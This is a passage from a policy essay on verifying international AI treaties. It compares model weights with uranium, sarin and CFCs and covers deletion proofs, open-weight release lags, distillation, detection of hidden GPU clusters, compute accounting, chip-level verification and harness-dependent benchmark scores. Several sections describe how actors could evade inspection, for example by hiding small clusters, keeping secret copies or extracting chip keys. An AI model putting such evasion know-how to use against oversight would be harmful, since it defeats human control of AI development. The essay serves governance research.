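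Inspectors can also read network logs, interview staff, protect whistleblowers and search other buildings, and any of these might reveal a hidden copy. If none does, they can be more confident that no copy exists, but they have not proved it.

Inspectors cannot prove that a government has destroyed all its sarin, just as they cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. The OPCW could check only the stocks that states declared, and a government could have hidden others. But a government that hides one per cent of its sarin and destroys the rest has lost 99 per cent of its arsenal, whereas a government that hides one copy of a model and deletes a thousand still has the whole model.

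Honest companies can have trouble too, because they may not know where all their copies are. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a procedure for a related task, removing particular training data from a language model. It notes that wiping the data from one store does not establish that it is gone from backups, caches, checkpoints (saved states of a model) or other copies. The procedure does produce an auditable record of the steps taken. A treaty could ask for a similar record, but this would show only that a company had followed a deletion procedure, not that the model no longer existed.

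Quantum physics offers, in principle, one way to prove deletion. Quantum states cannot in general be copied, and Broadbent and Islam used this to design an encryption scheme in which the recipient can prove that he has given up any chance of reading a message. The proof works only if he has not yet read the message. A company that has trained a model and run it on ordinary chips has already had the weights in ordinary, copyable form, so the scheme comes too late for any model that exists today. It also needs quantum equipment, and *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* reports that existing schemes of this kind are significantly inefficient in the standard setting, without extra idealised assumptions.

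### Leaks, releases and the four-month lag

In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for them, and by early March someone had posted them publicly online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model close in performance to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites both leaks in its report on securing model weights. It counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

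Leaks now seem to matter little, because developers publish strong models on purpose. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November, DeepSeek-V3.2 in December, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai in February 2026 and Kimi K2.6 in April. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, along with a technical report and some of its training software (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The day the weights appeared, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through one online marketplace. K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot can sue a company that ignores this requirement, but it cannot take the weights back.

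The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer who releases an open-weight model can no longer monitor its use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone can pass copies on and run them in private. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. RAND leaves published models out of its security advice because guarding one copy has no value when everybody has the model.

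How soon a dangerous ability reaches this point depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months between January and late May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of ability). For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap in score was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to outscore the older one, not just statistically tie with it. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0). It scored below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5), but their margins of error overlap.

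The gap is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that a poor hosting service could make an open model look worse than it is.

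Tests of particular skills give somewhat longer lags. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models did as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. According to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills as of October. These figures suggest that an ability found only in guarded models today will be in a freely available file within four months to a year.

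That record reflects companies' choices, and governments could forbid them to publish their models. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. But a ban is useful only if it takes effect before a model is published, and a treaty that takes three years to negotiate would arrive after several generations of open models.

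### Distillation

People can also copy what a model does without copying its file. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's ability. Its weights are different and may be far fewer, so comparing the two files would not reveal the connection. The developer still has to pre-train a model to start from, so distillation reduces the cost of catching up but doesn't eliminate it.

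According to a June 2026 publication by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the White House found in a memorandum of 23 April that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The accusation comes from one side of a commercial and military rivalry, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work. Distillation is also an ordinary technique that companies use on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

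Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, defeats a transfer clause more thoroughly than copying does. Copying moves a file that a treaty can name, but in distillation only answers cross the border, and they go to paying customers who mostly want help with code or homework. A state could ban the sale of answers abroad, or companies could look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but both measures regulate a service. The older treaties offer no precedent for this, because plutonium cannot be reproduced through a service.

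### Guarded weights

One objection is that copying is hard while a company keeps the weights on its own guarded servers. RAND, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, argues that the theft of several terabytes is easier to notice or prevent than the theft of a short document. Most people who work with a model also never need to read the whole file, so a company can limit them to an interface that returns answers but not weights. If the company let only 10 gigabytes a day leave its servers, a thief would need 100 days to extract one terabyte over the network.

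Security on that scale is still mostly a goal. RAND set out five levels of security, which FAR.AI's talk *Security* describes. A company at the first level can keep out amateurs, one at the third can cope with more advanced criminal groups or disloyal employees, and the fifth is for a company that a state's hackers have made their priority target. The speaker also says that some AI developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) is a first standard for the fifth level, and its abstract claims only that such defences "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still ranked protecting weights from top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

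A single theft is also enough to defeat a limit on possession. Suppose that ten companies hold comparable models and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The thief would have a whole model and could strip out the safeguards and pass it on, whereas breaking into one of ten plutonium stores yields only that store's plutonium.

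Before a model is released, copying its weights takes effort and carries a risk of getting caught, so a treaty that obliged companies to guard their weights could delay the spread of a dangerous model by months or years. But security cannot replace inspection. Guards and traffic limits protect against thieves, and they can't show an inspector whether the owner is cheating because the owner controls them. A government that wanted a secret copy would lift the traffic limits long enough to make one.

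Special hardware might change this. *AI Security Priorities* describes devices that would physically protect weights. If a model had been kept inside such devices since the start of its training, and rival governments both trusted them, inspectors could in effect count the copies by counting the devices. This would not work for models already in circulation.

### Bomb designs and the Khan network

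Nuclear controls have always had to deal with information that can be copied. Soviet spies took secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord, in a work that Hatz reviews, concludes that the key ideas of AI research would leak even under security as tight as Los Alamos's. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan copied designs for uranium centrifuges while working in the Netherlands, and Pakistan based its enrichment programme on them. His network later sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also received drawings of a bomb.

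Yet when Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, it had no bomb and no highly enriched uranium of its own making. Besides drawings, it needed thousands of precisely made centrifuges and years of practice with them. A shipment of centrifuge parts, seized on its way to Libya that October, helped to expose the network supplying it. The Soviet Union had stolen bomb secrets but still had to build reactors and extract plutonium, and it did not test a bomb until 1949.

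These cases show that copyable knowledge need not ruin a treaty, as long as using the knowledge takes something scarce that can't be copied. For AI, the obvious candidate is chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons, which are that computing is easier to detect, restrict and measure than a trained model. The Khan comparison therefore supports a treaty on chips, but not a clause that treats weights like uranium, because weights are closer to the drawings, which the nuclear regime never tried to count.

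The comparison also makes weights look easier to control than they are. Khan's drawings resemble the know-how for training a model, which a later RAND report finds harder to guard than weights, because people carry it in their heads and let it slip in conversation. But someone who steals that know-how still needs a great many chips to train a model, while someone who steals the weights needs only enough chips to run it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running a model of that kind costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Libya still had the most expensive part of the work to do after it got the drawings, whereas someone who steals weights has only the cheapest part left. Chip controls can therefore do much more against someone who has copied a training method than against someone who has copied a model.

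## What an inspector can and cannot see

Inspectors cannot count copies of a model, so they have to look for signs that somebody is training or running one. The equivalent approach works well under the older treaties because uranium, nerve agents and CFCs leave physical signatures, meaning measurable traces such as radiation, heat or chemical residue that reveal an item or activity. Training or running a model leaves traces too, but they come from the chips and look much the same whatever the model.

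### Traces of uranium, nerve agents and CFCs

Enrichment plants handle uranium as a gas, and tiny amounts escape and settle as dust. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories pick out single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure the share of uranium-235 in each. In 2003 inspectors sampled Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that Iran had heavily renovated. The laboratories still found particles of highly enriched uranium, and within months Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium there. The swipes did not show how the highly enriched particles got there. Iran blamed imported parts, and two years later the agency concluded that the evidence largely supported this.

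Nerve agents break down, but they leave distinctive traces. Sarin leaves an acid that has almost no other source, so chemists who find the acid in soil or blood can identify sarin after it has gone. The OPCW sends samples to at least two laboratories, which must keep passing its tests to stay on its list. In 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury, these laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the agent and found it very pure, but did not say who had made it.

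CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and stays there for about fifty years, so once production stops its concentration should fall at a predictable rate. In 2018 a team led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the fall had slowed by about half since 2012. The most likely explanation was new emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year, although governments were reporting almost no production. A year later another team traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Monitoring stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded higher readings when the wind blew from that region, and the team used weather models to trace the emissions back. Emissions dropped again after China clamped down. The measurements did not require China's permission, but the stations covered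 too little of the world to locate the source of the rest of the increase.

Swipes and laboratory tests work only if inspectors sample the right place, and in Iraq they did not. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the declared material, as their mandate required, and found it in place. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, partly in other buildings on the same site.

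The IAEA's answer was the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on enrichment and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swipe samples even where the state says it has no nuclear material. More than 140 states have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Inspectors also still need to know where to go. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. People often reveal a site this way, and physical traces then help establish what happened there. With AI, inspectors would have much less evidence to work with once they arrived.

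### Finding the building

An H100 and its share of the server draw roughly a kilowatt, nearly all of which becomes heat. A large AI data centre therefore needs a grid connection large enough for a town and enough cooling equipment to be visible in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates how these signs fade as a cluster shrinks, and Scher and colleagues estimated how hard each size would be to find. The last column of the table scales up to larger clusters their estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit above which their draft bans training. It assumes that larger clusters lose no efficiency.

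| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large site, often publicly reported | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a big chiller plant on a fairly small building | Probably easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Unclear | 12 days |
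| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months |

A group that hid a hundred chips in a container could train a model above the limit in about four months. That model would not necessarily be dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because, they argue, nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a dangerous one. But if a hundred chips can ever produce a dangerous model, satellites and electricity records are unlikely to reveal the group training it.

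The evidence for the 10,000-chip line is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open analysis, an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They sensibly attribute the gap to cooling equipment. Cooling towers are common on enormous buildings and rare on others, so a row of them beside a building of 2,000 square metres looks odd. A megawatt of AI chips, however, can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hotel. Intelligence agencies may do better than published research, but all this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

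Electricity records are of limited use for identifying AI clusters. A steady load of 10 megawatts could be an AI cluster, a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, an ordinary load for a mid-sized business. The records belong to utilities, and a government trying to hide a cluster would be unlikely to hand them over.

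Small enrichment plants, like hidden data centres, are hard to find, but an inspector who gets inside one can swab surfaces for traces of uranium. A data centre whose owner has wiped the machines leaves no such traces. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly gets around this by making it an offence to connect more than 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them, so inspectors who found a hidden cluster would not have to prove what it had been used for. They would still have to prove this at every declared site, where the chips are legal but some uses of them are not.

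Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings, partly because newer training methods may let many small sites act as one large one. Their approach depends on chip registers and a narrow supply chain. Inspectors who locate the chips this way still do not know what the chips are doing.

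### Working out what the chips did

Meters in a data centre show how much electricity it uses but not what for. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an early open language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts. Climate simulations and financial models can produce the same sort of load. Software that also looks at network traffic and memory use has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when the owners cooperated. Suppose a treaty body uses such software to monitor 10,000 jobs, 10 of them prohibited, and it misclassifies 5 per cent of both the permitted and the prohibited jobs. It would flag about 500 permitted jobs and 9 or 10 prohibited ones, so roughly one alarm in fifty would be correct.

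Even a perfect classifier would only identify the activity as training, whether the model was learning to design medicines or toxins. To find out which, someone would have to test the model, and capability tests are unreliable.

The easiest thing for an inspector to verify is that a chip is switched off. If nobody can confirm that a chip's use is permitted, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires it to be powered down and inspectors to keep checking that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same fallback. They expect monitoring of declared sites to succeed because an operator can cut the power to the building if everything else fails. They are probably right about the engineering, but they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. A government whose hospitals and banks depended on those chips would find shutdown the hardest clause to honour.

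A less drastic option is to let chips run models but make it impractical to train them. During training, chips constantly exchange proposed changes to the weights, whereas a group of chips that answers users only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest joining, say, 128 chips by fast cables and giving the group a very slow connection to everything else. Suppose such a group produces 100,000 tokens (word fragments) a second at four bytes each:

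100,000 × 4 bytes = 400 kilobytes per second

To train a trillion-parameter model with other groups, it might have to send about one byte per weight in each exchange:

1 terabyte ÷ 400 kilobytes per second = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Training normally needs thousands of exchanges, so the slow connection would make it impractical, but researchers keep reducing the traffic. Ansari cites work that needs only about a hundredth of the bandwidth, which would cut the 29 days to 7 hours, and a model trained across continents whose sites needed to synchronise only every 38 minutes. Those decentralised runs had reached about 10 billion parameters, far below the largest models. Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth limits need only minor changes to existing equipment. Ansari calls limits built into the chip speculative and notes that nobody has worked out which speed would stop frontier training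 without also stopping ordinary science.

Bandwidth limits also don't stop people from misusing an existing model, because the limits still let it answer questions. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't helping with dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought existing models were too weak for this to matter much. It will matter more if stronger models are already running when a treaty takes effect.

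### Checking the operator's account

The inspectors' other option is to make the operator declare every job and then check a sample. Ansari traces this idea to two earlier proposals, and Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues both build on it. Roughly, it would go like this:

1. During a training run, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals and records the code and data it used between one save and the next.
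2. The operator gives inspectors a hash of each file, a short string of characters computed from its contents. The hash does not reveal the contents, but the operator cannot later swap in a different file without the mismatch showing.
3. Inspectors choose some intervals at random. On a separate cluster that both governments trust, they load the earlier save, repeat the training and check that they get the later one.
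4. They subtract the declared jobs from the chips' estimated total, as in material accountancy.

If an operator has falsified 2 per cent of the intervals, 100 random checks have an 87 per cent chance of hitting at least one false one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The subtraction in step 4 is the weak point. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 3.65 million chip-days a year. If inspectors could measure its total use to within 1 per cent, as the IAEA expects at a reprocessing plant, they would still be unsure about 36,500 chip-days. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, so that would be enough for three prohibited training runs. Nobody knows what the real error would be. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would mistake other work for training.

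Baker and colleagues list further unsolved problems. The same calculation does not always give the same result on chips, which makes it harder to tell cheating from noise. Inspectors would also need a way to recognise declared code or data constructed to pass the check. The trusted cluster doesn't exist, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order" because each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the building, the chips or the software.

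Chips could also log their own activity. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner with access to the chip's software can reach them. The chip also contains a secret key, fixed at manufacture, with which it can sign a report on the software it is running. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 this reporting did not work for jobs spread across many chips, and the largest training runs use thousands.

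A more ambitious design, FlexHEG, puts a second processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case. The second processor would inspect everything entering or leaving the chip, count the FLOP and sign a record, and it could destroy its keys if somebody opened the case. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Ansari found that nobody had yet built one and tested it against physical attack. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and another 4 years before enough chips had them.

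Signed messages can also show roughly where a chip is. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. This location check is the closest thing a chip has to a radioactive signature, but it depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

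Under a treaty, the chip's owner may be a government with its own semiconductor laboratories, so no protection is certain to hold. Ansari argues that certainty isn't necessary. A state might break into a few chips, but attacking thousands one by one would be impractical, and inspectors could open some at random to look for damage. The IAEA already uses more than 23,000 seals this way. They can be breakable as long as breaking one leaves a mark. Ansari considers a flaw planted during design or manufacture more serious, since it would affect every chip in the batch. He based his ratings on his own reading of published work, not on a panel of engineers, and he doesn't consider what the mechanisms would cost.

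Baker and colleagues sort the possible methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The table shows what each layer can detect and how close it is to being ready for use, along with Ansari's rating where he gives one.

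| Method | What it observes | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Code, data and operations on the chip | Years of research, then years to replace chips | Needs trust in the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices and analysis still need development | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Total activity | Usable now for rough estimates | Cannot show purpose without re-running jobs |
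| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything staff know | Usable now | Depends on staff speaking honestly |
| Intelligence agencies | Anything they can find | In use | Other countries can't easily check their claims |

Whistleblowers may be more useful than the technical literature suggests. Training a leading model takes many people, and Scher and colleagues count 470 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5. Natanz also came to light through people, in that case an exile group. But an informant's claim about a secret training run would be harder to confirm than the exile group's was, because inspectors who reached the site would find no residue to sample. The draft by Scher and colleagues promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which the NPT does not.

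Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort, even if training can be spread across small sites and algorithms improve quickly. This is sooner than Ansari's timetable, probably because their scheme adds separate checking devices to data centres and does not depend on a new generation of chips. Weapons and other mobile devices that use AI are an exception. For weapons, they expect the same five years of effort to improve verification only from very limited to limited. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could act earlier if they allowed enough access, since inspectors on site can often make up for missing technology. Rules that can be verified may still not be the right ones. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this about their own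 work, noting that inspectors might prove that a model used less than a given number of FLOP without anyone knowing whether that made it safe.

### What inspectors could take away

The access that Scher and Thiergart recommend is riskier for AI than for plutonium. An inspector can verify a store of plutonium without taking any, but an inspector whose computer reads a weights file has a copy of the model, and the owner cannot later confirm that the inspector deleted it. The same is true of training data and code. A company that opened its files to inspectors from a rival country could let that country copy, within hours, work the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on.

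Governments have reason to worry that inspections could be used for spying. In January 1999, US newspapers reported that American intelligence agencies had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem when they check warheads, because the exact make-up of the plutonium inside is secret. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on a device called an information barrier. A radiation detector sits in a shielded box with a simple computer, which checks the reading against agreed values, such as a minimum mass of plutonium and the mix of isotopes typical of weapons. The computer then lights a green or a red lamp and discards the reading. The owner fears that the box will leak the reading, while the inspector fears that it always shows green. One remedy is to build several identical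 boxes and let the inspectors pick at random which to use and which to take apart. The specialists demonstrated prototypes, but no treaty has relied on them.

The trusted cluster would do for AI what the box does for warheads. It would receive the operator's files, repeat part of the training and report only whether the results matched. It is harder to build than the box. A warhead check needs one detector and a short program that never changes, but the cluster would need many powerful chips and would have to run whatever code the operator had written. It would also have to be more secure, because leaked weights would give a rival a working model rather than the few hints about a bomb design that a leaked radiation reading would give.

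Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks that even reports confirming only that a laboratory has stayed within its limits could, over time, show how often it runs experiments and how reliable its chips are, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. The rival can also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears this shares less, the other side becomes less certain and demands more access, and the demand increases the fear. He wants monitoring to be filterable, meaning the inspected party can verify exactly what the other side collected, kept and passed on. He calls it conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile government.

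Daley's argument for the loop draws on history but includes no measurements, and in some historical cases better monitoring helped. Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with making the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors at one kind of site could weigh the larger vehicles leaving a missile plant and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the plant. This was enough because missiles are big and heavy, so inspectors could check for them without seeing how the plant made them. So far, nobody has found a measurement of a data centre that separates permitted from forbidden activity as clearly.

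How much uncertainty to accept is then a political decision. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and no measurement could settle whether three inspections or seven were enough. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. An AI agreement could likewise cover only large clusters, which are visible.

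The speed of training and copying makes the compromise harder. Daley points out that if a regime detects a banned run only after someone has copied the model, it "provides information, not a warning". Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country accused of cheating has five days to explain itself, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours once the Executive Council orders a visit. Those deadlines are short for a treaty, but a thousand hidden chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and the owner could send the weights elsewhere before the inspectors arrived.

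The Council also has to agree on each visit by consensus, so either of its first two members, the United States and China, could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well, and their draft gives both governments everything the inspectors collect, unfiltered. A third country that let inspectors into its data centres would therefore be sharing whatever they recorded with both governments.

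## Controlled items defined by physics and models defined by capability

An inspector with complete access to a data centre, including the model's weights, would still have to decide whether the treaty forbids that model. Under the older treaties, a laboratory test usually settles this kind of question. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, shows whether uranium is above the 20 per cent line for high enrichment. The Montreal Protocol's annexes name each controlled gas, and CFC-11 is the molecule with one carbon, one fluorine and three chlorine atoms, regardless of who made it or why. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lists registry numbers, such as 107-44-8 for sarin, from the Chemical Abstracts Service, a catalogue that gives every known substance its own number.

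The Convention's lists also cover whole families of chemicals. The first entry in Schedule 1 describes a core structure and the side groups that chemists might attach to it. It names sarin and soman as examples but covers every variant that fits the description, including those nobody has made, so a weapons designer can't easily get off the list by adding a carbon atom.

Treaty drafters have to define dangerous models by what the models can do. They could list banned models by the hash of the file, but changing one weight in a trillion gives a new hash and a model that behaves the same. They also can't list a family of models the way they can list chemicals that share sarin's core, because no part of a network's structure corresponds to that core.

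### A definition nobody can test

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence by the ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Another version of their draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same definition. The definition makes the treaty's purpose clear, but nobody could use it to classify a model. A test could confirm that a model meets it only if the model destroyed humanity. A negative result would leave open whether the model was incapable, had the wrong tools or hadn't tried. And nobody can run any test until the model exists, which the drafters think may be too late.

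Testers could look for component skills instead, such as hacking or planning over long periods, and estimate the rest, but two governments could disagree in good faith about the estimate. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment without such a judgement and without setting off a bomb.

The drafters had trouble defining even the word "AI". Their definition covers any computer system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning", among other things, and they concede that it may be too broad because it might include spell-checkers. They still preferred a broad definition, because a treaty that banned only machine learning might encourage researchers to reach superintelligence by some other method. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had the same worry about poisons not yet invented.

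### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended use. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. It counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion.

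Waterworks use chlorine to make drinking water safe, and it is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules. Using it as a weapon still breaks the Convention. In January 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Syria had joined the Convention in 2013, so the attack violated it.

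The Novichok nerve agents, one of which was used to poison Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, show how long a control list can omit a known weapon. The Soviet Union developed them in secret, according to Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who revealed the programme in 1992. Negotiators finished the Convention's text that year and left the agents off its schedules. Poisoning someone with one was still illegal under the general-purpose criterion, but the declarations and routine inspections attached to Schedule 1 did not apply. After the Salisbury attack, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed adding two families of these agents, and Russia made its own proposal. The parties adopted both proposals in November 2019, their first change to the schedules, and the additions took effect on 7 June 2020.

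About ten weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found that the agent resembled the newly listed ones in structure. It was not itself on the list, but the general-purpose criterion still covered it.

The criterion is therefore the closest precedent for a treaty that has to cover things nobody has built yet, but it would be hard to apply to AI models. An AI version would treat any model as a weapon unless its owner intends it for peaceful purposes. With chemicals, inspectors can look for evidence of the purpose. If a company buys two tonnes of thiodiglycol, they can check whether it has an ink factory and customers for the ink. A general-purpose model has no particular use until somebody types a request. The commentary in AI Frontiers counts this generality as the first difference between AI and nuclear technology, and expects most uses of AI to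 be commercial. Quantity doesn't help inspectors either, because a pharmaceutical company and a poisoner each need only one copy.

A more basic problem for a treaty against superintelligence is that a purpose test catches people who mean harm, and Scher and colleagues mainly fear companies that don't. They quote the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people, and find this wording inadequate because it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence by accident. A company that trained a superintelligence while trying to build a better office assistant would pass any honest purpose test.

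### Scores that depend on the test software

Since purpose is a poor guide, a treaty might instead set a limit on measured ability. The leaders behind the Finnish and Norwegian call meant something like this by capability thresholds. In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks and grade the results. They must also choose a harness, the software that passes each task to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

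The choice of test setup can matter more than the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for OpenAI's model under two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model works through a problem before acting.

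| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose a treaty banned any model that scored above 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra would be legal at medium effort and illegal at high effort under the standard harness, and illegal at every effort setting under the Provider Adapter. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even people who follow the subject mixed up the test conditions. The comparison that spread after Astra's release set its 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the first score used the adapter and the second used the standard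 harness. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake.

A treaty could reasonably prescribe the harness and the settings, but this would only make the measurement repeatable. Any laboratory that followed the instructions would get roughly the same score, and the limit would be no more arbitrary than the 20 per cent line for uranium. But while uranium enriched to 90 per cent stays at 90 per cent when it leaves the laboratory, a model that scored 38.6 per cent in the prescribed harness could score 98.4 per cent in its owner's. The owner might also write a better harness a year after the test.

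High scores are therefore better evidence than low ones. A model that solves a hard problem without cheating is able to solve it, but a model that fails may only have lacked good software. Inspectors could use such a test to show that a model is over the limit, but not to show that it is under the limit. Most arms control inspections, however, are meant to reassure each side that the other is complying.

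Passing a benchmark also does not show that a model is dangerous. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as human-level general intelligence, despite its near-perfect score, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world lacks. A treaty limit would need a score that predicts catastrophe, and nobody has shown that any existing score does.

### What counts as success

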